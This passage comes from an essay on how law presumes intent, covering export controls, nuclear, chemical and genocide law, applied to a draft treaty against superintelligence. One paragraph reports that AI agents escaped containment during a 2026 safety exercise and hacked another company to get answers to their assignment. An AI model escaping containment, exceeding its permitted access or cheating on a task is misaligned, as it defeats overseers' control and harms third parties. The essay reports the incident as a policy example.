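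Canada never had to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been very difficult. But the rule didn't settle how much the Soviet Union owed, or whether the cost of searching empty tundra counted as "damage".

A similar rule could make a state pay when an unauthorised AI system in its territory damages computers abroad. The victims would not have to prove negligence, so they would not need the developer's files, but they would have to trace the attack, which is often harder than identifying a fallen satellite. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would cause human extinction, no one would survive to claim compensation, so a treaty would have to prohibit its development in advance.

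### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device beneath the Rajasthan desert, made with plutonium from that reactor. India called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it was studying uses such as mining and earth-moving. Canada replied that a peaceful device was indistinguishable from a bomb, and stopped its nuclear assistance.

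India's explanation could have been true. The United States had carried out more than two dozen explosions in a programme to develop civilian uses, and the Soviet Union eventually carried out over a hundred, for purposes such as creating reservoirs and extracting gas. But any country that learns to set off a nuclear device underground has learned much of what it needs for a weapon, whatever it plans to do next. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

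The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, avoids such arguments by prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Inspectors need to establish only that an event was a nuclear explosion rather than something else, such as an earthquake or a mine blast. The treaty is not yet in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, China and India, have not done so.

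China wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, and the negotiators agreed to a very narrow one. A review conference may consider permitting them, but only by consensus, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty in a way that rules out any military benefit. A country that believes it has a good civilian use must therefore persuade all the other parties before it conducts an explosion.

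### A compute limit that ignores purpose

A flat ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would work much like the nuclear test ban. Inspectors would count the chips, check how long they ran and look for a permit. They could enter the site, shut down the run and impose a fine without determining what the developer intended. American regulators can already fine exporters for violations without proving intent.

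By 1996 few countries wanted peaceful nuclear explosions, so a ban on them gave up little. Large AI models, by contrast, have many lawful uses, and a ban that ignores purpose would prevent useful work unless it came with a good licensing system. With licences, the developer explains the purpose before training begins, when inspectors can still impose conditions. It is much better to discuss purpose then than after a government has discovered a secret run.

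The other difference is that the test ban prohibits nuclear explosions themselves, while a FLOP count is only a rough measure of danger. If better algorithms allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute, a limit that was low enough when the parties signed the treaty will become too high, and a developer deliberately seeking superintelligence could stay below it. The parties would have to lower the limit or regulate the algorithms, and neither requires presuming anything about the developer's intent.

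Dangerous conduct can also occur without any developer intending it. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A law against seeking superintelligence would not cover such an event, but a duty to contain AI systems during testing would. The developer could defend itself by proving that it had taken all reasonable care.

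Deciding what was reasonable would be difficult. *The Due Diligence Defence*, a review of Canadian cases, critically examines the courts' use of hindsight and contrasts it with companies' task of designing systems to guard against events that nobody has yet encountered. AI developers would often complain that they too were being judged in hindsight. That complaint would be convincing for the first incident of a new kind but much less so for the second, so publishing details of each incident would gradually raise the standard of care.

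### The case for keeping intent

A single offence that does not require intent has to carry the same range of penalties for an accidental overshoot and a secret superintelligence project. A maximum penalty high enough to deter the project is far too harsh for the accident, but a rich developer may treat one suited to the accident as a business expense. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the 1943 food and drug case that Congress wanted to keep companies from seeing fines as a "license fee" for an illegitimate business.

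American food and drug law dealt with this by creating two levels of punishment. When Park was convicted, a first violation carried up to one year in prison and a $1,000 fine, with no proof of intent required. If prosecutors proved an intent to defraud or mislead, the maximum rose to three years and $10,000. An AI law could likewise punish any unauthorised run above the limit, subject to a due-diligence defence, and reserve long prison sentences for cases where prosecutors prove that the defendant was trying to build superintelligence.

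Intent also determines how society labels the offender. As Jackson pointed out in *Morissette*, the Air Force could have sued Morissette for the value of the casings even if he had taken them innocently. He might then have owed $84 without being a thief. In a world that had banned superintelligence for fear of extinction, "seeking superintelligence" would be a much worse label than "thief", and it would lose its force if courts also applied it to people who had miscounted their FLOP.

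Fear makes it tempting to drop the requirement to prove intent. Jackson cited research by the legal scholar Francis Sayre, who found that some American courts had convicted people of sedition without such proof, partly by analogy with offences such as selling bad milk. Sayre noted that the pressure to convict in those cases was strong, and it would be at least as strong after a frightening AI incident.

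The argument for requiring intent matters most for military force. Courts accept liability without intent largely because the penalties are light and the stigma is small, and neither is true of an airstrike on a data centre. People who fear superintelligence can reply that a well-meaning developer's model could kill as many people as a malicious developer's, which is a good reason to stop both training runs. But a well-meaning developer will probably shut down when inspectors explain the danger, while a determined one may move the model elsewhere. Evidence of the developer's intent therefore helps a government judge whether anything short of force will work.

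## Knowledge and presumptions in export control

American export control combines most of the devices discussed so far and already covers AI chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, companies need a licence to send certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations, decides on licences and penalises violations.

### What an exporter knows

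Suppose an American distributor gets an order for 390 H100 chips from a company that is three months old. Exporting the chips to the country of delivery requires no licence, but exporting them to China would. The distributor is not allowed to fill the order if it "knows" that the buyer will send the chips on to China.

The regulations define knowledge broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, as quoted in a post on NYU's compliance blog. BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts. Unlike the Model Penal Code's similar rule, this definition has no exception for someone who actually believed the opposite, and it covers future events, so a distributor can "know" what its customer will do next year.

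In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" in its definition of knowledge, but never adopted the change. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against Amplifier Research, points out that the regulations also do not specify when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. This omission matters for any large organisation. The draft superintelligence treaty has the same gap, since it presumes an aim without specifying whose.

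BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a buyer may be hiding the real use or destination of the goods. Examples are an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery, a buyer who refuses to explain what the goods are for, and a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case it has to inquire. If the answers don't resolve the suspicion, it should hold the shipment and consult BIS or apply for a licence. Shipping anyway gives BIS evidence of the exporter's knowledge.

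A red flag therefore works like a permitted inference combined with a duty to investigate. The duty arises before the sale, when the distributor can still ask the new company where its data centre is and how it will power 390 chips.

Penalties depend on the exporter's state of mind. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties without proving knowledge. Congress has since replaced the statute, but the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still applies this rule. If a distributor's clerk misreads a specification and the company ships a restricted chip to China without a licence, BIS can fine the company up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Acting with knowledge of a violation is a separate civil charge. A criminal conviction carries up to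 20 years in prison and requires proof that the person acted wilfully, which generally means they knew they were breaking the law.

### Presumption of denial

BIS often reviews companies' licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse a licence unless there is a good reason to approve it. BIS decides what counts as a good reason. Despite the name, this policy does not link a basic fact to a presumed fact.

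The default can differ between plants owned by the same company. In a December 2024 letter, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained about the policies for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC's Beijing plant faced a presumption of denial, its Shanghai plant had an exception for equipment for an older wafer size, and its Shenzhen plant had a third policy.

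BIS can also change the default without learning anything new about the applicant. In January 2026 it switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some AI chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200. A treaty body could use a presumption of denial for permits to train above the limit, which would be strict but would not accuse the applicant of anything.

### The foundry rule

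The closest thing in current law to a presumption about AI development concerns foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design and may not know what a design is for. According to Alper, a Reuters reporter, chips that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo were later found in AI processors sold by Huawei, which is under heavy American sanctions. The House Select Committee on China has written that Huawei obtained millions of chips from TSMC through front companies.

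BIS had first tried a red flag, which from October 2023 required foundries to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. But some chips with fewer transistors turned out to be powerful enough to need a licence, and customers could misdescribe their designs, so BIS concluded that foundries could not rely on the customer's word.

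BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, replaced suspicion with a presumption. The presumption applies when a foundry makes a logic chip at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, which modern processors use. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean denser chips.) The chip is then presumed to belong to the most restricted class of AI chips and to be designed or marketed for data centres.

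The presumption is false for most chips. Phone processors come from the same production lines, and BIS acknowledged that the rule could catch a "substantial number of low-risk transactions". BIS chose the process node as the criterion because a foundry can verify it immediately. A criminal court would almost certainly reject such a presumption under the test the U.S. Supreme Court applied in Timothy Leary's marijuana case. It is tolerable in export control because most companies could easily rebut it in one of three ways.

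| Who vouches for the chip | What overcomes the presumption | Change in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorized" | Still open |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a U.S. arms embargo | It attests that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed to designers from certain countries |
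| An approved packaging company | The same attestation | Closed to the same designers |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and the first list of packaging companies had 24. Other designers could qualify as authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and let the foundry report their details to BIS. From 13 April 2026, that status was to last only 180 days after a designer applied for full approval.

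The transistor count is an estimate, equal to the chip's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. If a process fits 90 million and a customer orders a chip of 300 square millimetres, the count is 27 billion, which is under the limit. But if another company then puts two of these chips into one package, the total rises to 54 billion and exceeds the limit. BIS therefore wants the attestation from whoever does the packaging.

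Only the kinds of evidence that BIS has listed can rebut the foundry rule's presumption. Suppose an unapproved designer has made a 45-billion-transistor chip for network switches. Its design files and customer contracts might convince anyone that the chip is useless for AI, but they would not overcome the presumption. The designer would have to seek approval, or the foundry would have to apply for a licence. A closed list makes decisions quick and hard to manipulate, but some honest designers will fail to rebut the presumption because their evidence is of the wrong type.

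### Does the rule still stand?

For about eighteen months, it was unclear whether a chip presumed to be restricted needed a licence to go to a designer outside China. BIS had issued the foundry rule within days of the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A foundry might still have to presume that a chip was restricted, but that presumption no longer clearly led to a licence requirement. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman was still asking BIS to confirm that the foundry rule applied. A presumption matters only if another rule attaches consequences to the presumed fact, as Article XII does in MIRI's draft.

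Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, asked the administration in June to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, kept the foundry presumption and closed some of the routes for overcoming it. In the Korean trade press, 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) explains that designers based in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia and other countries of concern can no longer use transistor counts to overcome the presumption. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned shell companies from splitting an AI processor into chips that each stay under the limit.

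Smaller designers without approval had been the main users of those routes. A Malaysian start-up with a 5-billion-transistor chip for cameras now has to win BIS's approval. BIS considers an applicant's record of buying advanced chips and complying with export controls, and a start-up has little record of either. A designer with a Chinese parent is not eligible for approval at all under the 2025 criteria, so the presumption is irrebuttable for its chips and the foundry can only apply for a licence. In under two years, BIS made a rebuttable presumption irrebuttable for some companies by removing ways to rebut it, without changing the presumption itself.

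### From the purpose of training to its volume

BIS has also tried to control how buyers use AI chips. In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, it warned that exporters may need a licence if they know that a buyer will use chips to train an AI model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered cloud providers and Americans who support such training in other ways.

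This guidance did not presume a purpose, so an exporter had to know, in the broad sense described above, what the finished model was for. That is hard to establish for a general-purpose model, because the same system can answer customers' questions and sort intercepted messages. Cloud computing made it even harder. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could generally use chips abroad that it could not import.

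Under the November 2026 rule, the licence requirement mostly no longer depends on purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Purpose still matters for an exemption covering systems that recommend products or posts.

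The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could complete the chatbot firm's run of 3×10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. BIS therefore lets a Chinese company rent, without a licence, enough computing power to break MIRI's limit. The two limits have different purposes, since BIS wants to keep an American lead and MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence.

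BIS began with a rule about dangerous purposes and then added one about customers and quantities, which a data centre can check from its own records. BIS did not need to presume that every large Chinese customer was working for the army. The new rule refers to "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" because an executive order has made President Trump's preferred term for AI the official one.

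Another presumption is based on ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. Under the rule, an exporter that knows a business has a blacklisted owner but cannot find out the size of its share must get a licence. BIS suspended this affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Blacklisted companies are presumably as likely as before to use their subsidiaries to get around the restrictions. The United States used the presumption as a bargaining chip, and rival states could do the same with a presumption in a treaty between them.

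### Goods from Xinjiang

The best evidence on how often anyone rebuts a strong presumption comes from import controls. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in effect since June 2022, responds to China's use of forced labour among Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. It requires American customs officers to presume that any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, were made with forced labour, and to keep them out of the country.

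An importer can rebut the presumed fact by seeking an exception. It must follow the government's guidance, answer every inquiry and show by clear and convincing evidence that nobody used forced labour. Customs must report each exception to Congress. The importer can instead dispute the basic fact by showing that nothing in the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, in which case the law does not apply.

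By August 2025 Customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth about $3.7 billion. It had refused roughly 10,000 and released roughly 6,000, and the rest were pending. Customs had granted no exceptions to the presumption. Importers got their goods back by tracing their cotton or polysilicon to somewhere else, so the release rate of more than a third doesn't show that the presumption is easy to overcome.

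The refused goods in these figures were not necessarily all made with forced labour, since many importers send a shipment elsewhere or give it up because assembling the documents would cost more than the goods are worth. Importers who do have clean goods from Xinjiang face a worse problem, because independent auditors cannot work freely there and Chinese law can punish firms that help with foreign sanctions. These importers have to prove to a high standard that no forced labour was used, with evidence controlled by a government that denies the problem exists.

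Congress probably expected and accepted this, since the law was meant to move supply chains out of Xinjiang. Judging by the figures, an AI developer could often win a dispute over whether its run exceeded the limit, because it has logs, but would rarely win one over its aim. A developer in a country that refuses inspectors would find it hardest to clear itself, even if it were innocent.

### Why trade rules can presume so much

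These rules govern who may trade in particular goods. A designer that fails to overcome the foundry presumption cannot get its chip without a licence, which may ruin its business, but BIS has not found that it did anything wrong. Mistakes are easier to accept for that reason, and because a company can apply again. The foundry rule expressly provides that a company refused a place on the approved list may still get licences or later approval.

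Neither rule presumes that someone is pursuing a catastrophic goal. The foundry rule classifies a chip, and an engineer could measure the chip's performance if BIS allowed that as a rebuttal. The knowledge standard does concern a state of mind, but that state of mind is what the exporter knew about its customer, and the exporter's own motive hardly matters.

BIS can keep such a system running because it controls every stage. Congress has exempted it from the usual duty to consult the public before changing a rule. When BIS seeks a penalty, an administrative judge recommends a decision, but the head of BIS makes it. Companies can go to court, as Iran Air did, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Foreign companies accept this because they want American technology. In November BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter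 controls on their chips. The United States has no such authority over China, and China would hardly let an American agency judge its laboratories' intentions.

Finally, the usual result in export control is a refused licence or a fine, though the fine can be large. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without licences. BIS did not have to prove a wilful violation to obtain that penalty, but prosecutors would have to prove one to obtain a prison sentence. American export law therefore requires more proof of what the accused knew as the penalty becomes more severe. MIRI's draft does the opposite, because it presumes a dangerous aim when the consequence may be an airstrike.

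## How international courts and weapons treaties infer purpose

Unlike American exporters, governments can reject presumptions they dislike, and they seldom agree in advance to let others presume bad intent. But states hide what they are doing and give false reasons for it, so international courts have let accusers rely on indirect evidence. The negotiators of the main weapons treaties mostly asked whether a state's materials fit its stated purpose, which is easier to check than the purpose itself.

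### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, arguing that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. It relied on a naval officer who said he had seen two Yugoslav minesweepers load mines and leave port a few days before the explosions. In *Corfu Channel* (International Court of Justice, 1949), the Court found that his account did not prove where the mines had gone. It said so serious a charge required more certainty, and it never established who laid the mines.

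Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court refused to presume this. A state's control over its territory and waters does not show that it knows of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control often keeps the victim from getting direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on "inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as they leave no room for reasonable doubt.

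The Court then assembled the circumstantial evidence. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, in view of Albanian lookout posts. When the British later swept the channel, Albania protested about the minesweeping but not the minelaying, and it never opened an investigation. The Court concluded that Albania had known about the minelaying. Because Albania had not warned approaching ships, the Court held it responsible for the deaths and damage.

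Britain won without proving anything about Albania's purpose, because Albania's duty to warn ships depended only on what it knew. Treaty drafters can use the same approach. A duty for governments to report unauthorised training runs they know about is far easier to enforce than a ban on seeking superintelligence.

If investigators found the chatbot firm's secret cluster, its location would not prove under *Corfu Channel* that the government knew about it. The firm's 390 chips would draw roughly half a megawatt, which officials could easily overlook. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need well over 100 megawatts, so someone in government would almost certainly have approved its grid connection. A government that complained about spy satellites but did not investigate the firm would be acting much as Albania did.

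The Court added that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. A poor explanation strengthens the accuser's inferences, but the accuser still has to prove its case.

### When intent must be the only reasonable inference

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Governments rarely announce this intent, so accusers usually have to infer it from what soldiers did.

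In Bosnia's case against Serbia (2007), the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence and held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. In Croatia's case against Serbia (2015), it described this as "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the evidence in the Bosnian case met the standard only for Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The evidence in the Croatian case never met it. Much of the violence in both wars could be explained as an effort to drive people out.

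Critics said this made genocide nearly impossible to prove. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) called the approach "structurally designed" to make findings of genocide rare. The Court had a chance to relax the test in The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court found that Myanmar's forces killed at least 10,000 people and destroyed all or part of about 392 villages during "clearance operations" in 2017. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

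On 19 November 2026, the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the Court's first such finding against a state. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that the Court kept the high standard of proof and the "only reasonable inference" test. But the Court clarified that genocidal intent need not be a state's only intent. For example, an army may want both to defeat rebels and to destroy a group.

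The judges therefore had to decide whether any explanation without genocidal intent could account for the evidence. Myanmar said it was fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that the attacks had happened but found many features of the operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. In *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, Green points out that fighting terrorism does not explain why soldiers shot villagers who were running away, or why the authorities replaced Rohingya villages with bases and settlements for other groups. He thinks a policy of expulsion would not explain these acts either.

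The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for these abuses. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they accused the majority of keeping the old test in name while applying it more loosely. Milanovic thinks this description is partly accurate, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that genocide is now hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, wants courts to test rival explanations by asking whether the evidence supports each explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

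Klamberg's two questions suit AI well. The chatbot firm would say that it trained the model to make money. The evidence may well support this, but a firm can seek profit and also aim to build superintelligence, since it may expect superintelligence to be very profitable. The accuser would have to show that making an ordinary commercial product could not reasonably explain everything the firm did. A training run of 3×10^24 FLOP would be far from enough to show that. If a court accepted the run as proof anyway, it would turn the test into a presumption, which is what the dissenters feared in Myanmar's case.

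A state's defence can also limit the explanations it can offer. Earlier in the case, Myanmar argued that the evidence was consistent with an intent to deport the Rohingya rather than destroy them. This was an awkward defence because it meant admitting another grave crime. By the main hearings, Myanmar seemed to have switched to counter-terrorism, as Just Security's *Proving Genocide* describes. Similarly, a government that denies a training run took place can hardly explain what the run was for. A fair tribunal should consider the obvious innocent explanations even if the accused does not offer them.

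Much of the evidence against Myanmar came from two UN bodies. The Court used the fact-finding mission's findings with some caution because the mission had applied only a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, although the Court considered its methods rigorous. EJIL: Talk! reports that the Court gave considerable weight to the other body, which had collected evidence to the standard of a criminal trial. Inspectors under an AI treaty should therefore record how sure they are of each finding. A report that only meets the "credible evidence" standard in MIRI's draft would be a poor basis for inferring anyone's aims.

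### Types and quantities

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose, because a ban on every chemical that can kill would close much of the chemical industry and a list of banned chemicals would miss new ones. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but it was also the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale in the First World War. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

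The owner has to satisfy both parts of the definition. Suppose a country holds 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, and says it is all for ink. If its ink factories use five tonnes a year, the accuser can point to the mismatch without knowing what anyone planned to do with the rest. The country might be able to explain the excess, for example with a large export contract. If it can't, the excess counts as a chemical weapon even if no document mentions mustard gas.

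Both the Convention and MIRI's clause apply a damning label based on a quantity. But the Convention compares the quantity with a use that the state has named, so the state can defend itself with sales records and factory plans. MIRI's clause compares the chatbot firm's training run with a fixed number, so the firm could not defend itself by showing that its product needed every FLOP.

The Convention does set a fixed limit for its most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes sarin and ricin. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. These chemicals have so few peaceful uses that a low limit hardly restricts legitimate work. A state that exceeds the limit breaks the rule, but the Convention does not presume that it is planning an attack.

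A definition based on purpose can reach further than its drafters expected. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman in Pennsylvania smeared irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, because she had a toxic chemical and no permitted purpose for it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to cover such a local crime. Legislators who copy a definition from an AI treaty could also end up with a law that covers more than they intended.

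The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains less language about intent. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectorate, so states have often had to judge one another's justifications from a distance. UN inspectors with special powers in Iraq were able to apply this reasoning about quantities when they found that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could need.

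American criminal law has two levels of offence for biological agents. Under 18 U.S.C. 175(a), someone who knowingly develops or possesses an agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. Subsection (b), which Congress added in 2001, sets a maximum of ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that is "not reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose such as genuine research. Under subsection (b), prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to make a weapon.

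Subsection (b) does not presume weapons intent, but it can still apply to harmless people. In 2002 prosecutors charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, who had found old anthrax samples while clearing out a broken laboratory freezer and moved two vials to another one. He avoided a trial by entering a programme for minor offenders. A two-level AI law could use this test for its lesser offence, but people like Foral would still depend on prosecutors to use good judgment.

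### Foster's criteria

Under Article II of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. A country could prepare extensively before it had a finished bomb, so American senators asked when manufacture begins. William Foster, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered them in July 1968.

Foster said no comprehensive definition was possible, but he offered guidance. Facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would producing components that "could only have relevance" to a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling nuclear material for a peaceful programme would be allowed if done under safeguards, meaning international inspection. Inspection would help allay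 suspicion, but it would not settle whether an activity was legal.

These criteria are an American interpretation and do not bind other countries. They are mainly useful for separating equipment with one use from equipment with several. A component that works only in a bomb is strong evidence of purpose by itself, but enrichment is not, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An accuser therefore needs further facts, such as secrecy, military involvement or weapon designs. Even with such facts, people disagree about purpose, as they have over Iran.

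A training run is much more like uranium enrichment, because it can serve either a chatbot business or a superintelligence project. It is hard to name a component useful only for superintelligence, at least until someone knows how to build it.

### When inspectors cannot rule out diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium) in good time. Its standard safeguards agreement covers diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find out what a government wanted the material for.

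Under paragraph 19 of the agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that any diversion occurred, but it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The Board used this rule against North Korea in 1993. The government had said it separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. The agency asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council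 on 1 April 1993. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

Japan had a much larger gap in its accounts. In 2003 it acknowledged that its plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculations predicted, enough for about 25 bombs by the agency's measure. Further study reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, mainly by accounting for plutonium lost in waste and correcting overestimates of how much the fuel had contained. The Board did not report Japan, which had let inspectors in throughout. Japan's alliance with the United States probably helped, but there was also a sound reason to treat the two cases differently, because measurement errors explain missing plutonium in a large, open plant much better than they explain a refusal to admit inspectors.

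Paragraph 19 puts the risk of doubt on the inspected country, as a reversed burden of persuasion does. It is easier to accept than MIRI's clause because the doubt concerns where material went, which good records can resolve. The result is also only a report to a body that must then decide what to do, and the report does not itself authorise an attack. An AI treaty could use nearly the same wording to allow the treaty body to refer a matter to its members if inspectors cannot verify that a cluster has not carried out a prohibited run.

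Nuclear material has to be kept somewhere, and inspectors can weigh and sample it. A finished training run leaves no such residue on the chips, and the model can fit on a few disks. Unless someone monitored a large data centre from the start, inspectors may be unable to verify what it was used for, even if it did no prohibited training. A referral rule would need reliable records to exist before countries became answerable for them.

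### Refusing to cooperate

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. They also argue that states could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification. Otherwise, a violator could defeat even excellent verification technology by keeping inspectors out.

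A refused inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when honest countries rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating, and that 90% of cheating countries would refuse an inspection. If 30% of honest countries would also refuse because they fear spies, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only to 25%. If inspectors protect secrets well enough that only 3% of honest countries would refuse, a refusal raises it to about 77%. Baker and colleagues concentrate on confidential verification methods, and their presumption would be much fairer if those methods worked. Many of the methods still need to be built or tested against determined opponents.

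The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem. A country facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and limit access to some rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. If it refuses every alternative, its stated need for secrecy becomes less convincing. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the arrangement has not been tested in practice.

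International tribunals have been wary of drawing conclusions from withheld evidence. In the Bosnian case, Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to order complete copies and argued that the burden of proof should shift. The Court did neither and did not say what it inferred from the missing passages. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh objected in his dissent that the minutes could have clarified the central questions. In a 1999 dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body went further, saying that panels may draw adverse inferences when a government withholds information, but it let stand the panel's decision not to do so.

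In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice addressed Myanmar's non-cooperation when it discussed the weight of the evidence, separately from the burden of proof. The court also found that Myanmar had broken a 2020 order to preserve evidence by destroying what remained of several burned villages and building a government base on the site of another.

Baker and colleagues propose presuming a violation, which is a much smaller step than presuming an aim. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is decent evidence that it is hiding something, but rather poor evidence of what. If the chatbot firm's government turns inspectors away, it may well be hiding a training run above the limit, but it may equally be hiding a military system, a commercial model or its own failure to supervise the firm.

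### What would "types and quantities" mean for AI?

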